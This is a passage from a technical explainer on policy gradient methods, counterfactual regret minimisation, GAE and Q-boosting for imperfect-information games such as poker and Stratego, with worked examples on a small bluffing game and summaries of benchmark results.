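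This is odd, because the driver expected only 4/3 before setting off and was certain to reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's version of the puzzle, in which the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the trip at the start but would refuse the same offer at an exit. The two valuations differ because the average at an exit counts a trip twice if it reaches the second exit, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

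### What a driver at an exit can change

Researchers disagree about how the driver should reason at an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver can choose only the current action and must take behaviour at the other exit as given. Both actions are then worth the same at p = 2/3, so the driver has no reason to change it.

Lipman describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that a new probability will apply now and at any later exit. The only policy this driver would never want to change is to continue with probability p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, about 1.19. The slope of the expected payoff in p is 4 − 6p from the first exit, which already includes the effect at the second exit, and −3 from the second. Weighting each slope by the probability of reaching that exit and adding them gives 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9. This sum counts the effect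 at the second exit twice, the same mistake as adding a term for extra visits to the policy gradient theorem.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* describes the first approach as causal decision theory, in which the current choice does not affect choices on other visits. If beliefs are proportional to visits, the derivative for an action equals the visit frequency times the action's causal expected payoff. The equilibria described earlier, where the gradient has no uphill direction, are therefore causal equilibria. The paper attributes the derivative formula to earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and by Piccione and Rubinstein.

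It may seem strange that changing one visit at a time gives the gradient, since a change in p applies at both exits. But if p rises by a small amount δ, J changes by

(4 − 6p)δ − 3δ²

The first term is the sum of the effects of changing each visit separately. The second is the extra effect of changing both together, which becomes negligible as δ shrinks.

For larger changes, this extra effect can matter. In one of the paper's examples, a player chooses between L, C and R and cannot tell a first visit from a second. With the player's other decision fixed, the expected payoff is 5 times the probability of L times the probability of R. A player who always picks C gets 0, and changing the action on only one visit does not help. Always picking C is therefore a causal equilibrium, and the gradient gives no direction of improvement. Choosing L and R with probability 1/2 each gives an expected payoff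 of 5/4.

Evidential decision theory rules out this equilibrium, because it treats the current choice as evidence that the player makes the same choice on every visit. Every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse is true. For the driver, all three conditions give p = 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein object that causal reasoning does not explain why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-off when the next exit will look identical. A learning program can avoid this question if it chooses p before the trip, because J does not depend on the driver's beliefs at an exit.

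A program can find the best policy for a single player with perfect recall in polynomial time, but without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even with only one information state. Finding an approximate causal equilibrium is easier, because gradient descent gets within ε of one in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Solving a two-player zero-sum game is NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend the causal and evidential equilibria to games with several players and analyse how hard they are to compute.

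### Gradient methods and their rivals

The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, in which regret matching beat projected gradient descent, includes three kinds of single-player problem. In simulation problems, an agent cannot tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. In detection problems, it searches a network for members of hidden groups and forgets any unsuitable candidate it has already checked. The third kind consists of random trees. The largest problem has about 23 million nodes.

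The comparison also included AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, and Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the global optimum. Most runs had a limit of four hours. Some of the results were:

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
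| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching+ is a variant of regret matching that resets negative regrets to zero after each step. For Gurobi, convergence means proving that a policy is globally optimal, which is much harder than finding a point with no uphill direction.

AMSGrad converged more often than any other method, so the weak results for projected gradient descent do not extend to all gradient methods. But AMSGrad needed tuning. The figures use the best of its 27 settings for each problem, and the best of four step sizes for projected gradient descent. Regret matching has no step size to tune. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, both projected gradient descent and regret matching+ reached the same value, but the first took 45 minutes and the second took 7.

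The driver problem is small enough that we can work through regret matching by hand. At the starting point p = 1/2, only continuing has positive regret, so p jumps to 1. Leaving then looks much better, and p falls to 1/4. The next two values are about 0.731 and 0.663, which are close to 2/3. Projected gradient descent with α = 0.1 gets about as close in the same number of steps, with p taking the values 0.6, 0.64, 0.656 and 0.662.

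Tewolde and colleagues apply regret matching directly to the gradient of J. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the usual method for poker, would weight each decision as if the player had always tried to reach it. This weighting is ambiguous for the driver, because trying to reach an exit could mean reaching it once or twice.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best policy. On a random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took almost two hours to find the optimum of 1.00. Projected gradient descent stopped at 0.97 and regret matching at 0.93, both within seconds.

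Large first steps can also leave regret matching stuck. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a player who chooses one probability x and receives payoff 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2. From x = 0.4, only one action has positive regret, so regret matching jumps straight to x = 1. The payoff there is 0, the lowest possible, but regret matching never leaves because the slope is also 0. A gradient method with small steps would climb from 0.4 to 1/2. They also construct a payoff for which gradient methods settle on a lower peak near their starting point, while regret matching jumps past it to the best policy.

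## Estimating the gradient from sampled games

The exact algorithm visits every edge of the tree, which is impossible in a game as large as Stratego or no-limit poker. A program can instead play games with the current policies and estimate the gradient from the results. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

### REINFORCE on a game tree

Player i plays one game to the end and receives payoff u. The program then goes back over player i's own decisions. For each information state s where player i took action a, it computes ∇log π(a | s), the direction that makes the action more likely. The estimate of the gradient is the sum of these directions, multiplied by the payoff:

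ĝ = u Σ ∇log π(a | s)

A positive payoff makes every action in the game more likely, including the bad ones, and a negative payoff makes them all less likely. These errors cancel on average, as Kalogiannis and Farina prove for game trees. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇η(z) = η(z) ∇log η(z), and therefore

∇J = Σ η(z) u(z) ∇log η(z)

Each edge on the path adds one term to log η(z). The terms for opponents and chance do not depend on player i's parameters, so only ∇log π(a | s) at player i's decisions remains in the gradient. Since η(z) is the probability that a sampled game ends at z, the right-hand side is the average of ĝ, so ĝ is unbiased. Player i can compute it without knowing the opponents' policies, the odds of the deal or the hidden cards.

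Player 1's decision with Low at the reference point shows why the formula for ĝ doesn't need to include a reach probability. In a softmax policy, the derivative of log π with respect to the logit for betting is 1 − b after a bet and −b after a check. Here b = 1/2, so the derivatives are 1/2 and −1/2.

| Course of play | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the betting logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, Low, bet, fold | 1/16 | +1 | +1/2 |
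| Enter, Low, bet, call | 1/16 | −2 | −1 |
| Enter, Low, check | 1/8 | −1 | +1/2 |
| Any other | 3/4 | varies | 0 |

The average contribution is 1/32 − 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/32, the exact slope. Player 1 makes this decision in a quarter of games, and the other three quarters contribute zeros. Including those zeros in the average applies the reach weight, so the program must divide by the total number of games. Dividing by the number of times the decision came up would give 1/8.

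A single game gives a very noisy estimate of the slope. The standard deviation of a game's contribution is about 0.33, more than ten times the slope. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the slope, the program has to play about 11,100 games.

Kalogiannis and Farina give two bounds on this noise for payoffs between 0 and 1, neither of which depends on reach. With a softmax policy, the variance is at most 2D², where D is the height of the tree. If the program stores probabilities directly, the bound is A²D²/ε, where A is the largest number of actions at any information state and ε is the smallest action probability. The ε appears because the derivative of log π is then 1/π, so an action with probability 0.01 contributes 100 times the payoff whenever it occurs.

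### Why counterfactual values are harder to estimate

Some methods, including those based on regret, need counterfactual values. Sampled games reach an information state in proportion to its full reach, but a counterfactual value includes only external reach, so the program must divide by the player's own reach. This is a form of importance sampling, which reweights samples to correct for how often they come up.

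Suppose player 1 enters with probability 0.01 and everything else stays at the reference point. In 1,000 games, player 1 will enter and hold Low about five times. To estimate the average counterfactual value of the decision player 1 then faces, the program multiplies each payoff by 100. It records +100, −100 or −200 in those games and 0 in the rest. The expected value of this estimate is −3/8, which is correct.

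Multiplying by 100 leaves the standard deviation at about 25 times the average, because both estimates rely on the same five games. But it makes the estimates larger in absolute terms, which can disrupt training. A neural network has to fit targets that are almost always 0 and occasionally −200, and a single −200 can shift weights that every information state shares. Liu and colleagues note that these estimates can be as large as the size of the game. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it estimates reach-weighted values, for which the sampling frequency is already the right weight, but it learns more slowly at rare decisions.

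### Ways around the division

One option is external sampling, which tries every action of the learning player. In the bluffing game, the program would sample a card and player 2's reply, then try leaving, betting and checking. Half the samples contain Low whatever the value of e, so the program doesn't need to divide by the learning player's own reach probability.

External sampling has to follow many branches, a number Liu and colleagues put at about the square root of the size of the game. In Stratego, this means visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information states per iteration, compared with at most about 4,000 when sampling a single game. External sampling also needs a simulator that can go back to an earlier position and try another action.

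Another option is to keep single sampled games but reduce their noise. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give every action a guessed value, or baseline. If the sampled game does not include an action, the program uses its baseline. For the action that the game does include, it uses

baseline + (sampled value − baseline) / probability of sampling the action

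The correction occurs with exactly the probability it is divided by, so the average is right even if the baseline is wrong.

Suppose player 1 holds Low, the program samples a bet half the time, and the baseline for betting is the true value, −1/2. If player 2 folds, the estimate is −1/2 + (3/2)/(1/2) = 5/2. If player 2 calls, it is −7/2. The estimate is very noisy even with a perfect baseline, because player 2's reply is random. But the program can apply the same formula to the reply, with baselines of +1 for a fold and −2 for a call. The corrections to these baselines are zero, so the value after a bet is always their average, −1/2. Passing that value up the tree makes the estimate for betting exactly −1/2 in every game.

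Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern in Leduc poker. The improvement was very small unless they combined action-dependent baselines with passing the corrected values up the tree. With both, the variance fell by three orders of magnitude. When they also used CFR+, a faster regret-based rule, their method needed about 250 times fewer iterations than plain sampling to reach the same exploitability. However, baselines only reduce noise from later in the game. The program still divides by the probability of reaching the decision, so the estimates can be very large.

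*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes that division by having the learning player sample actions from a policy that never changes, such as a uniform one, while the opponents use their current policies. With a uniform policy, the learner in the bluffing game would enter in half of the sampled games throughout training, even if its current policy entered only 1% of the time. Every estimate at the decision with Low is then half of the true counterfactual value. Since this factor is the same in every iteration and for every action, the program can leave it in.

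However, the sampled games no longer resemble real play, and uniform choices rarely reach positions that require a long series of correct moves. McAleer and colleagues prove a guarantee that weakens as the smallest own reach under the sampling policy shrinks, and they leave open how to choose a good sampling policy. Their method also replaces the final payoff with a learned value for each history, so its accuracy depends on how accurate those values are.

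### Critics

Most policy gradient programs use a critic, a learned estimate of values, to reduce noise in the gradient. Whether the gradient stays unbiased depends on the critic's inputs and how the program uses its output.

The safest use is as a baseline that the program subtracts from the payoff. As with the exact gradient, the subtraction cancels out, because the average of ∇log π(a | s) over the player's actions is zero:

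Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = 0

A poor critic can therefore add noise but not bias.

The baseline can depend on cards that the player cannot see. Player 2 calls with the same probability whatever player 1 holds, so the average above is zero for each of player 1's cards. A program can therefore train with a critic that sees the full history, then discard the critic before real play. When player 2 faces a bet at the reference point, this critic's value is −3/2 if player 1's card is High and +1/2 if it is Low.

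A critic that estimates action values can replace the payoff. At each decision, the program adds Σ q(s,a) ∇π(a | s) over all the actions, not only the one it sampled. This removes the noise from sampling the action and everything after it, but errors in the critic affect the gradient directly. The gradient estimate is unbiased if the critic gets the differences between the actions' values right. If the critic valued player 2's call at −1.1 instead of −2/3, the gradient would lower c instead of raising it.

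For player 2's calling logit, whose true slope is 1/32, exact critics give these variances per game:

| Estimate | Variance | Unbiased with an inaccurate critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff alone | 0.233 | No critic |
| Payoff minus value of the information state | 0.168 | Yes |
| Payoff minus value of the history | 0.085 | Yes |
| Sum over actions, values at the history | 0.085 | Not in general |
| Sum over actions, values at the information state | 0.0016 | Not in general |

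The last two rows differ because a critic given the card adds the randomness of the deal to the gradient estimate. It contributes −1/4 when the card is High and +3/4 when it is Low. A critic given only the information state averages over the cards and contributes 1/12 after every bet. That average is harder to learn because it changes whenever player 1's policy changes.

Problems arise when a critic is given the hidden state but not what the player knows. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) uses a navigation task in which the colour of a beacon identifies the good exit. An agent that has seen the beacon will usually do well, and one that has not must guess, but the critic gives both the same value because the state of the environment does not record whether the agent has seen the beacon. Baisero and Amato prove that such a value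 is generally a biased estimate of the agent's expected return, and often not even well defined. Using it purely as a baseline would still be harmless, but using it in place of later rewards introduces bias.

They solve this by giving the critic both the hidden state and the agent's record of observations and actions. A full history in a game tree contains both. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the policy network's memory can replace the record, so the critic does not need a second network to process it. In a pursuit task with two quadrotors, this critic learned faster than one with a separate record.

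### Bootstrapping and generalised advantage estimation

A program can also bootstrap from the critic's values for later positions. Let V(h) be the critic's value for the learning player at history h, and let hₜ be the history at step t. In a game with a single payoff at the end, the change in value at each step is

δₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

with the actual payoff in place of V at the terminal history. These changes are called temporal-difference residuals. Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, adds them up with decreasing weights:

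Â = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final payoff minus V(hₜ), which gives an unbiased gradient. At λ = 0, only the first residual remains, so the estimate is less noisy but depends on the critic's accuracy at the next position. A common compromise is λ = 0.95, which gives a residual 20 steps later a weight of about 0.36.

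The best choice can vary even within one game. For Ataraxos, a Stratego program, Sokota and colleagues used estimates of this kind for moves but only final outcomes for the initial arrangement of pieces. They also trained only on moves with large estimated advantages. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and, for reasons they have not explained, improved final performance.

### Why GAE stays noisy in self-play

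Fan and Farina (2026) show in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that some of the noise in GAE remains even if the critic is exact.

In a game tree, every random event is a move by chance, so each action leads to exactly one next history. With an exact critic, the first residual therefore equals the advantage being estimated. Every later residual is the advantage of a later action, by whichever player takes it. These later advantages average zero, so they add only noise. In single-player tasks, this noise usually fades as the policy settles on one action, but it can persist in games with hidden information because players often have to keep randomising at equilibrium.

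At the equilibrium of the bluffing game, betting and checking with Low are both worth −1, so the advantage of a bet is 0. After the bet, player 2 folds with probability 1/3 and player 1 gets +1, or calls with probability 2/3 and player 1 gets −2. GAE with λ = 1 subtracts the value of −1 and gives an estimate of +2 or −1. These estimates average to the correct advantage of 0, but neither equals it. Player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding only on average over the two cards player 1 might hold. When player 1 holds Low, the choice changes the payoff by 3. If player 2 could see that card, they would always call and the noise would disappear.

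Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, uses a critic that gives a value Q(h,a) to each action at each history. The value of a history is the policy's average, V(h) = Σ π(a | h) Q(h,a), where π(a | h) is the acting player's probability of a. The residual compares the next position with the action that led to it:

δ⁺ₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ,aₜ)

The estimated advantage is Q(hₜ,aₜ) − V(hₜ) plus the new residuals weighted by powers of λ as before. If the critic is exact, every residual is zero and the estimate equals the true advantage in every game.

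An approximate critic also helps. At the reference point, a bet with Low has an advantage of 1/4. GAE with λ = 1 and an exact critic gives +1.75 after a fold and −1.25 after a call. Suppose the action-value critic is exact at player 1's decision but estimates the fold at 0.8 instead of 1 and the call at −1.6 instead of −2. Q-boosting then gives +0.55 after a fold and −0.05 after a call. Both methods average 1/4, but the gap between the two estimates is 3 with GAE and 0.6 with Q-boosting.

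Fan and Farina prove that Q-boosting gives an unbiased gradient at λ = 1 for any fixed critic, if the games are sampled from the current policies. At smaller λ, errors in the critic can bias it. They also prove that if later random actions matter, a sufficiently accurate action-value critic gives a smaller mean squared error than GAE with a perfect critic. In their version of Matching Pennies with payoffs of ±1, a critic error below 1/4 is enough.

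### Testing the remedy

Fan and Farina's Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) adds Q-boosting to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. VRPO keeps this limit, adds a regulariser that pulls the policy towards uniform play, and trains a critic that takes the full state of the game as input.

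They tested it on three games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex are board games in which players cannot see each other's moves and lose a turn if they choose an occupied cell. The third was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The games have 23 million to 52 million information states. Each run had 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games each.

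With matched settings, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of all four rival policy gradient methods. Two of the rivals are useful for checking the explanation. MAPPO uses GAE with a critic that sees the whole game, while IPPO uses GAE with a separate critic for each player. The table gives their average exploitability at two values of λ:

| Game | VRPO, λ = 0 | VRPO, λ = 0.95 | MAPPO, λ = 0 | MAPPO, λ = 0.95 | IPPO, λ = 0 | IPPO, λ = 0.95 |
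|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.138 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.220 | 0.120 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.104 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.111 |

If later actions are the main source of noise, MAPPO should improve at λ = 0, where GAE ignores them, and VRPO should hardly change. Both predictions hold in all three games. IPPO gets worse at λ = 0, which suggests that its critic is not accurate enough to rely on alone. VRPO still beats MAPPO at λ = 0, so ignoring later actions closes only part of the gap between them.

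The size of VRPO's advantage depends on the strength of the regulariser, which Fan and Farina also varied. When each method uses the best value tested, VRPO's lead over the best rival shrinks, with exploitability of 0.086 against 0.095 in Dark Hex, 0.089 against 0.103 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and 0.099 against 0.102 in Liar's Dice. The last difference is within the statistical error. With the weakest regulariser, VRPO was the most exploitable of the five methods in every game. Q-boosting therefore seems to reduce a real source of noise, but the headline figure of 15% partly reflects a setting that suits VRPO better than its rivals.

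Exploitability cannot feasibly be computed exactly in larger games, so Fan and Farina compared VRPO with existing programs. In Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, VRPO beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.152 points per game over 100,000 pairs of deals. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as much training. In two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against Slumbot over a million hands. Fan and Farina do not consider this a decisive win.

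VRPO took between 3.6% and 9.2% longer per iteration than MAPPO. The critic has to value every available action, which would take a lot of computation in Dou Dizhu, where a player may have to choose among 27,472 moves, so Fan and Farina split each move into a series of smaller choices with at most 35 options each. Continuous actions would require approximating the sum over actions. Like PPO, VRPO has no general proof of convergence when neural networks represent the policy and the critic.

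## Advantages and counterfactual regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the best-known method for solving poker games, adds up a player's regrets at each information state and chooses actions with high totals, rather than following the gradient of expected payoff. However, these regrets are the advantages from the policy gradient multiplied by a different reach probability. This connection raised hopes that policy gradients could share CFR's convergence guarantee. A proof that they did was published, but its authors later found a mistake in it.

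### How CFR works

If a player and its opponents change policies over a series of games, the player's regret is the extra total payoff that the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents. After one game at the reference point, player 1's regret is 5/16 and player 2's is 1/16, the same gains used to compute exploitability.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, split this regret into parts that a program can reduce separately at each information state. For action a at s, the immediate counterfactual regret is the counterfactual value of a minus the policy's average counterfactual value:

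r(s,a) = η_−i(s) [q(s,a) − v(s)]

To see why external reach is the right weight, compare the policy used in iteration t with some fixed alternative π*. Player i's gain from switching to π* is

Σ η*_i(s) Σ π*(a | s) r_t(s,a)

where the outer sum runs over player i's information states and η*_i(s) is own reach under π*. Now add up these gains over all iterations. The alternative never changes, so η*_i(s) and π*(a | s) stay constant and only the regrets r_t(s,a) accumulate. Since own reach is at most 1, the total regret cannot exceed the sum, over information states, of the largest positive accumulated regret at each. If every local total grows slowly, so does the overall regret.

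At the reference point, player 1's positive regrets are 3/16 for entering and 1/8 for betting with Low, for a total of 5/16.

The usual way to keep the local totals small is regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. If no action has positive regret, it gives them all the same probability. Starting from the reference point, the first three policies are:

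| Iteration | e | h | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

In iteration 1, betting with Low has regret 1/8 and checking has −1/8, so b rises to 1. Player 2 then calls every bet, which gives checking a regret of 1/2 in iteration 2. The total regrets become 1/8 for betting and 3/8 for checking, and b falls to 1/4. h drops because Player 1 is already betting every High card, so betting has zero regret, checking has negative regret, and the rule falls back on equal probabilities for one iteration.

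The policies can keep jumping around like this, but their average settles down. Because payoffs are linear in sequence form, the best fixed policy against a series of opponents is also the best response to the opponents' average policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the NashConv of the average policies therefore equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by the number of iterations. The average must weight each policy by its own reach, as explained earlier. In games that are not zero-sum, CFR guarantees only a weaker outcome called a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) notes.

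Zinkevich and colleagues prove that after T iterations of regret matching, a player's average regret is at most

Δ |S_i| √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |S_i| is the number of the player's information states and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. For player 1 in the bluffing game, this is 4 × 3 × √2/√T, or about 17/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take 2.88 million iterations, but CFR usually needs far fewer than the bound suggests.

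Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² histories, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. They sampled the cards, so each iteration visited only 18,496 histories. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the policy's exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

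A later version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later policies more weight in the average. Researchers used it to solve the full game of limit hold'em in 2015. Schmid writes that nobody really knows why CFR+ often converges much faster than its proven rate.

In games too large to store every regret in a table, a neural network can estimate the regrets instead. Most such methods imitate the original CFR rather than its faster successors. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that imitates the newer variants and learns from sampled games. The method converged faster than similar neural methods in standard test games and played better in a large poker game.

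### The advantage is a rescaled regret

Srinivasan and colleagues derive the link between the two methods from the relation between q and counterfactual value. Dividing the counterfactual value of an action by η_−i(s) gives q(s,a), and dividing the average counterfactual value by the same number gives v(s). Subtracting one from the other,

q(s,a) − v(s) = r(s,a) / η_−i(s)

The advantage is therefore the immediate counterfactual regret divided by external reach. For player 2's call at the reference point, the regret is 1/16 and the external reach is 3/8, so the advantage is 1/6. This matches the direct calculation, in which a call is worth −2/3 and the policy's average value is −5/6.

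An advantage and its regret always have the same sign, so at any one information state both methods favour the same actions. They differ in how much weight they give to each information state. The table shows the weight that each method puts on the advantage, and the resulting signal in favour of betting with Low, first at the reference point and then when player 1 enters only 1% of the time:

| Method | Weight on the advantage | Signal at e = 0.5 | Signal at e = 0.01 |
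|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | External reach | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Policy gradient, stored probabilities | Full reach | 1/16 | 1/800 |
| Policy gradient, softmax | Full reach × action probability | 1/32 | 1/1,600 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains CFR's weighting as a way to keep updates from vanishing at rarely visited information states. This is true only when the player's own choices make the state rare. If opponents never play the actions that lead to the state, its external reach is zero and CFR doesn't learn there.

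CFR also avoids the zero-reach trap, in which player 1 never enters and so never corrects a bad plan for both cards. In this trap, betting with High and checking with Low each have a counterfactual regret of 1/2, even though player 1 never holds a card. One iteration of regret matching corrects both decisions, and entering then becomes profitable.

### Three update rules

Srinivasan and colleagues used the identity to design policy updates for neural networks. In each update, a critic estimates the action values, and the program treats those estimates as constants. A(a) denotes the advantage q(s,a) − v(s), and A⁺(a) denotes A(a) with negative values replaced by zero.

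Q-based policy gradient (QPG) is the ordinary policy gradient, summed over all actions:

QPG = Σ ∇π(a | s) A(a)

Regret policy gradient (RPG) instead treats positive advantages as regrets and moves the policy in the direction that shrinks them:

RPG = −Σ ∇A⁺(a)

CFR is designed to limit the positive part of accumulated regret, which can never exceed the sum of the positive parts of the individual regrets. For example, regrets of +2 and −1 accumulate to 1, while their positive parts add up to 2. RPG is based on the reasoning that reducing this sum should help to reduce the positive part of accumulated regret.

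Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) keeps the form of QPG but ignores negative advantages, as regret matching does:

RMPG = Σ ∇π(a | s) A⁺(a)

RPG looks different from QPG, but both point in the same direction. In A(a) = q(s,a) − v(s), the critic's value q(s,a) is a constant, so only v(s) depends on the policy. For an action with positive advantage,

−∇A⁺(a) = ∇v(s) = Σ ∇π(a′ | s) q(s,a′) = QPG

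The last step holds because subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient. Actions with negative advantage contribute nothing, so if n actions have positive advantage, the RPG gradient is n times the QPG gradient.

With two actions, at most one can be better than the policy's average, so RPG and QPG are identical whenever the advantages are not zero. This covers every decision in two-player Kuhn poker. With three actions, n can be 2. Suppose that each action has probability 1/3 and that the values are 3, 2 and −2. The average is 1, and the rules change the logits in these proportions:

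| Action value | Advantage | QPG | RPG | RMPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

RPG doubles every entry in the QPG column, which has the same effect as a larger step size at that information state. RMPG is a different rule. It does not change the logit of the second action, although that action is better than average. It also slows down as a good action becomes more likely. If the better of two actions has probability p, RMPG raises its logit by 1 − p times as much as QPG does.

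### The poker experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the rules on Kuhn and Leduc poker. The policy and the critic were neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. The program updated the critic 128 times for every update of the policy, so that the action values were reasonably accurate before the policy changed. It also rewarded randomness in the policy, although the theory includes no such reward.

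Srinivasan and colleagues compared the rules with two other methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy gradient method whose critic estimates v(s) instead of q(s,a). Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), introduced by Heinrich and Silver, trains one network towards a best response and a second to imitate the average of past play. They had also wanted to include a version of CFR that learns from sampled games with a neural network, but they could not get it to train stably.

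The main measure was NashConv. For NFSP they measured the average policy, which is the one it is designed to improve, and for the policy gradient methods they measured the current policy. In two-player Leduc poker:

- NFSP improved faster at first, but QPG and RPG were comparable in the long run.
- All three new rules converged much faster than A2C.
- RMPG seemed to level off.

Each method also played against fixed opponents, which were average policies from 500 iterations of CFR. QPG and RPG scored higher than A2C and eventually higher than NFSP.

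QPG and RPG probably performed so similarly because they are nearly the same rule, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest. None of the methods got very close to equilibrium. *OpenSpiel* (2019) later compared NFSP and the regret-based rules in two-player Leduc poker and reported that the lowest exploitability in any single run was about 0.2. The experiments show that policy gradients can compete with NFSP without storing a large memory of past play, but not that the identity with regret caused the improvement, since QPG is an ordinary policy gradient with a different critic.

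### A convergence theorem and its correction

The original 2018 paper also included a proof that policy gradients converge in two-player zero-sum games. It covered the case where a program stores every probability in a table, computes exact gradients and projects the result back to valid probabilities after each step. Under the theorem, with a step size of 1/√k in iteration k, a player's total regret after K iterations would grow only in proportion to √K. Average regret would then shrink in proportion to 1/√K, and the average policies would approach an equilibrium.

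The proof relies on Martin Zinkevich's earlier analysis of gradient steps with projection, a method called generalised infinitesimal gradient ascent (GIGA). For a single repeated decision, GIGA keeps regret below

√K + (√K − 1/2) |A| Δ²

whatever the payoffs turn out to be. In a game tree, a policy gradient step performs GIGA separately at each information state. But the payoffs in this case are reach-weighted values, so GIGA limits the sum of

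η_i(s) r(s,a)

over all iterations, with η_i(s) taken from the current policy each time. CFR's guarantee requires a limit on the sum of r(s,a) alone. The 2018 proof got from one to the other by dividing by the smallest own reach that occurred during the run.

That division would work if all the regrets were positive, but regrets can be negative, and own reach changes from one iteration to the next. Suppose an action's regret alternates between +2 when own reach is 0.1 and −1 when own reach is 1:

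| Iteration | Regret | Own reach | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Even | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total per pair | +1 | | −0.8 |

After 1,000 iterations, the weighted total is −400, which makes the action look bad, although its true total is +500. Dividing −400 by 0.1 gives −4,000, which is even further from the true total. The player seldom reaches this decision when the action would have been good and always reaches it when the action would have been bad, so the weighted total mostly reflects the bad cases.

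In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues published a corrected version that adds a term proportional to K to the regret bound, so average regret may never fall to zero. Such a bound is almost uninformative, because any series of policies has regret of at most K times the range of payoffs. The abstract still mentions "previously unknown convergence guarantees", so a reader could easily miss the change.

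The correction also applies to their stronger update, which differentiates the value of each information state separately and weights every advantage equally. An advantage is a regret divided by external reach, which changes as the opponents learn, so the same problem arises with different weights.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proof. They hoped the weights would do little harm because step sizes shrink over time, which makes policies change more and more slowly. However, they found a counterexample in which regrets alternate between positive and negative by ever smaller amounts, and the positive part still grows too fast. They do not know how often such sequences occur in real training. The correction removes the proof of convergence without showing that policy gradients fail to converge.

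In the bluffing game, the flaw affects only player 1's decisions with High and Low, where their own reach is e. Player 2's own reach is always 1, so the weighted and unweighted regrets are equal and the √K bound still holds for player 2. The bound also holds for both players in any one-shot game.

One way to restore the guarantee is to run GIGA on counterfactual values, which is a form of CFR. But the combined step is then no longer the gradient of expected payoff, and a program that samples games has to divide by the player's own reach again. Another way is to train against an opponent who always plays a best response. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) proves that policy gradients converge to an approximate equilibrium in this setting. Later proofs for players who learn at the same time, including one by Liu and colleagues,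 add a regulariser.

### Neural replicator dynamics

The softmax policy gradient differs from CFR by two factors, the player's own reach probability and the action probability π(a | s). The second factor makes the policy slow to revive an action it has nearly ruled out. This matters in games because a bad action may become good when the opponent changes strategy. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) removes this factor with a one-line change to the program.

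Their method, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), changes each logit in proportion to the advantage alone:

q(s,a) − v(s)

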